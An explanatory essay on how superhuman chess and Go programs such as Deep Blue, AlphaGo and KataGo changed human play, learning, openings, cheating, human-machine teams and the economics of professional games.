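IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match in May 1997. Other players could not use Deep Blue, but the chess programs they could buy caught up with the best human players between 2002 and 2006, according to Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) in *Computers and chess masters*.

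Machines took longer to win at Go than at chess. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech history of the contest, programs had beaten top professionals only by starting with four extra stones. Rémi Coulom, who introduced the search method they used, guessed in 2014 that winning without this handicap might take another ten years. It took about a year and a half. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

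Now the person needs the extra stones. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. He had said beforehand that winning an even game was "currently impossible", as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports. Elo ratings, which predict results from past games, give an idea of the gap. A player rated D points below an opponent should score

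1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, notes that no person has reached 3,900, while DeepMind reported 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor. At that distance, the best human player would win about one game in 1,600.

### Participation and prize money

Chess.com, the largest chess site, had about 100 million registered accounts at the end of 2022 and about 200 million in 2025. Many of these accounts are inactive, and much of the growth came from the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. The figures still make it hard to argue that strong programs drove people away from chess, though they don't show that the programs attracted people to it.

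The record for Go is mixed. Beheim's database of high-level games contains 56,509 from 1992 to 2015 (about 2,350 a year) and 31,559 from 2016 to mid-2024 (about 3,700 a year). Part of the rise may come from better record-keeping, and the database provides little evidence about amateurs. In Japan's annual leisure survey, the number of Go players fell from several million around 2010 to under two million ten years later. That decline began long before AlphaGo, so AI probably didn't start it, but AI didn't reverse it either.

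Top prizes have not grown with the audience, though the best players can still make a very good living. The 2024 world chess championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million, down from $3 million for Kasparov's title match in 1990, and the drop is much larger after inflation. In Go, Shin Jin-seo won about 1.4 billion won in 2022, roughly what Lee had won in 2014, his best year.

### Studying with a machine and playing without one

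Professional Go players got better after AlphaGo. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. If the chance was 52% after the player's move and 55% after the program's, the player had lost three percentage points.

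After superhuman AI arrived, decision quality rose by 0.60 points a move, with a further 0.52 for novel moves. A player who improves by 0.6 points on each of 25 opening moves gains about 15 points in all, which matters a great deal between evenly matched opponents.

A move counted as novel if it created a sequence of moves not found in any earlier recorded game. AlphaGo had played a famous one, move 37 of its second game against Lee. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a person choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Shin and colleagues show in a chart that novel moves became more common among professionals too, but they don't give a single figure for the increase.

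Two other findings suggest that AI caused the improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that play hardly changed after AlphaGo's debut and improved only after open-source programs and analysis tools appeared. Players apparently learned little from seeing AlphaGo win until they could use a program to analyze their own games. Bilalić and colleagues also describe a study of players in the South Korean army, who had no access to these programs. The army players did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did.

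Chess players improved more gradually. Bilalić and colleagues compared the moves of top players from 1985 to 2021 with those of a strong program and found a fairly steady rise in quality. The best players under 20 improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading, and the best players over 65 did so in the mid-2010s. Top players showed no clear gain from the newer programs based on neural networks. In 1958 Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster up to that time, at 15 years and 6 months. His record stood until 1991, and by 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months.

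This is the opposite of never-skilling, because the machine gave young players more practice than they could have had before. A student who copies homework from a chatbot gets a better mark, but a chess player can't use a program during a tournament, so studying with one helps her only if she remembers or understands something afterwards. The tournament ban places little burden on players, who can still use any program at home. However, these studies cover professionals and other elite players, who are unusually determined to learn. A casual player may look at the program's best move and forget it immediately.

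### Understanding or memory

Players could have improved just by memorising the moves programs play in the opening, where the same positions recur. The 2020 study supports this explanation. Most of the gain came in the first 50 moves, and none was readily visible in moves 51 to 140, where almost every position is new. If players had absorbed general principles, some of the gain should have appeared there too.

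Memory matters. In the second game of the 2026 match, KataGo opened with one of the long sequences that players have learned from AI, in which a single wrong move can ruin a position. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin Jin-seo followed it correctly for more than 50 moves, settling a quarter of the board. But he had to work out the rest of the game himself. He had planned to avoid fighting, but changed his mind at move 102, cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two, and won the fight that followed.

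Shin and colleagues found that professionals' moves also improved where they differed from the program's choice. This is good evidence that the players weren't only copying, but it isn't conclusive, since a player can also memorise a program's second choice.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* tests more directly whether people can use an idea from a machine in positions they haven't seen. It looks for ideas that the program AlphaZero used and people did not. Four chess grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these ideas, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that players can learn more from a machine than a list of moves, at least when somebody chooses the examples well.

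### More uniform openings

Many players complain that AI has made everyone open the same way. Beheim measured variety with the effective number of openings,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening i. If players use four openings equally often, the number is 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of games and the others for 1% each, it is only about 1.2.

By this measure, variety in Go was at its lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee. It rose moderately when AI arrived. Openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. But Beheim's measure covers only the first two moves, so it could miss players' moves becoming more alike later in the game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep increase since 2017 in how often people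 choose the same move as a program.

Play can become more novel and more uniform at the same time. The first professional to try a move suggested by AI breaks with centuries of practice, but many others then copy it. Chess960 partly remedies this uniformity in chess by starting each game from one of 960 arrangements of the pieces, which makes memorised openings nearly useless. Players have to think for themselves earlier in the game, but nobody has shown that this makes them stronger.

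Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". He was probably too pessimistic, because programs that taught themselves without human games came to favour many openings that people had already found.

### Lee Sedol and the cheats

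Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". AI may not have been his only reason. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korea Baduk Association, which runs professional Go in South Korea, and he was past the age at which most players peak. In August 2026, Yeon Ji-an of the Korean newspaper Financial News reported that Lee had described himself as someone who lost his job to AI, but had added that there was no need to panic.

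It was an unusual way to lose a job, because tournament organizers still wanted him and he could play as well as before. But he had lost the chance to be the best at something, which had made the work worthwhile to him. A loss like this would not show up in wages or test scores. Younger professionals, who grew up with programs they could never beat, may not feel it as strongly.

Strong programs also made cheating easy. In 2019 officials caught the chess grandmaster Igors Rausis with a phone in a toilet during a tournament, and he later lost his title. The following year, the Korea Baduk Association suspended a 13-year-old professional go player for using AI in an online game. Organisers search players for devices and compare their moves with a program's. The comparison gets harder as honest players learn to play like programs, because a long run of perfect moves played from memory online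 looks much like one copied from a second screen.

### When a person and a program beat the program

For some years after Deep Blue's victory, the strongest chess came from people and programs working together. In 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. He drew the first match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. Kasparov concluded that working well with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player. Business writers later called such teams centaurs and used them as a model for work with AI.

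The teams did well because programs of the time calculated accurately but misjudged some long-term plans, such as trying to break through a completely blocked position. A person could notice these mistakes and overrule the program. If a good correction gains as much as a bad one loses, overruling helps only when the person is right in more than half of the disagreements. A person who is right in six out of ten improves the team's play. Once the program is so strong that the person is right in only one out of ten, the team does best if the person always agrees with the program, and it then plays exactly as well as the program alone.

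The advantage shrank as programs improved and had mostly disappeared by the late 2010s. In official correspondence chess, players may use programs and have days to think about each move, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Go hardly had such a period, because by the time professionals could run a strong program at home, it was already far better than they were.

Chess is poor support for the hope that people will always be useful partners to machines. The partnership between players and programs lasted perhaps 15 or 20 years, and it ended even though the players were as good as ever. But chess has a fixed aim, and a program can play itself millions of times and score each game exactly. In much other work, somebody has to decide what the result should be.

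The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* describes an example from a publicity event in March 2026. Lee and the head of an AI company discussed what a Go program for beginners should offer, including smaller boards. The company's AI then built one in about 20 minutes, using an existing open-source engine. Lee played it briefly and thought it was stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced in 2016. He contributed nothing to its strength, but somebody had to say what the program was for. The history of chess doesn't indicate how long that kind of contribution will stay valuable.

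### Why people still pay the players

Shin Jin-seo received 50 million won for each game against KataGo and another 50 million for each win, 250 million in all, plus a luxury car, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). KataGo is free to download, so if the sponsors had only wanted good Go moves, they would have had no reason to pay him more than the price of the electricity to run it. They paid him because people wanted to watch a person play. Lee made the same point at the event in March, saying that a player's moves contain personality and emotion and that "the human game can continue". Chess programs also play championships against one another, and they play better than any grandmaster, but far fewer people watch.

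An organiser who replaced the players with programs would save their fees but lose the audience, whereas a hospital that replaced a doctor with an equally good machine would keep its patients. Tournament rules also ban machines, which prevents players from using one to beat everyone who doesn't.

This protects people who perform, but not everyone who knows the game well. Viewers once depended on professionals to tell them who was winning, but now they can read a program's estimate on the screen. A teacher who reviews amateurs' games for a fee now competes with free software.

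Some other activities have the same protection, and many have little or none:

| Activity | Do buyers want a person to do it? | Do rules keep machines out? | Could an employer gain by replacing people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Live concerts | Mostly | No | Rarely |
| Judging court cases | Many people do | Usually, by law | Yes, a government could save money |
| Making pottery | Some buyers do | No | Yes, for everyday crockery |
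| Translating manuals | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Finding polyps | Patients mainly want them found | Partly | Yes, if the machine is reliable |

Pony rides and racing protect horses in much the same way, but they employ only a small fraction of the number that once pulled ploughs. Professional games are even more selective because spectators mostly want to watch the best players, so having more good chess players would not create an equal number of jobs in chess.

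The protection can also cover a skill in one setting and not in another. In the late 1920s, films acquired recorded sound and no longer needed musicians to accompany them. The musicians could play as well as ever, and people still paid to hear live music in concert halls and dance halls. But cinema audiences had come for the film, and within a few years cinemas had dismissed thousands of musicians.
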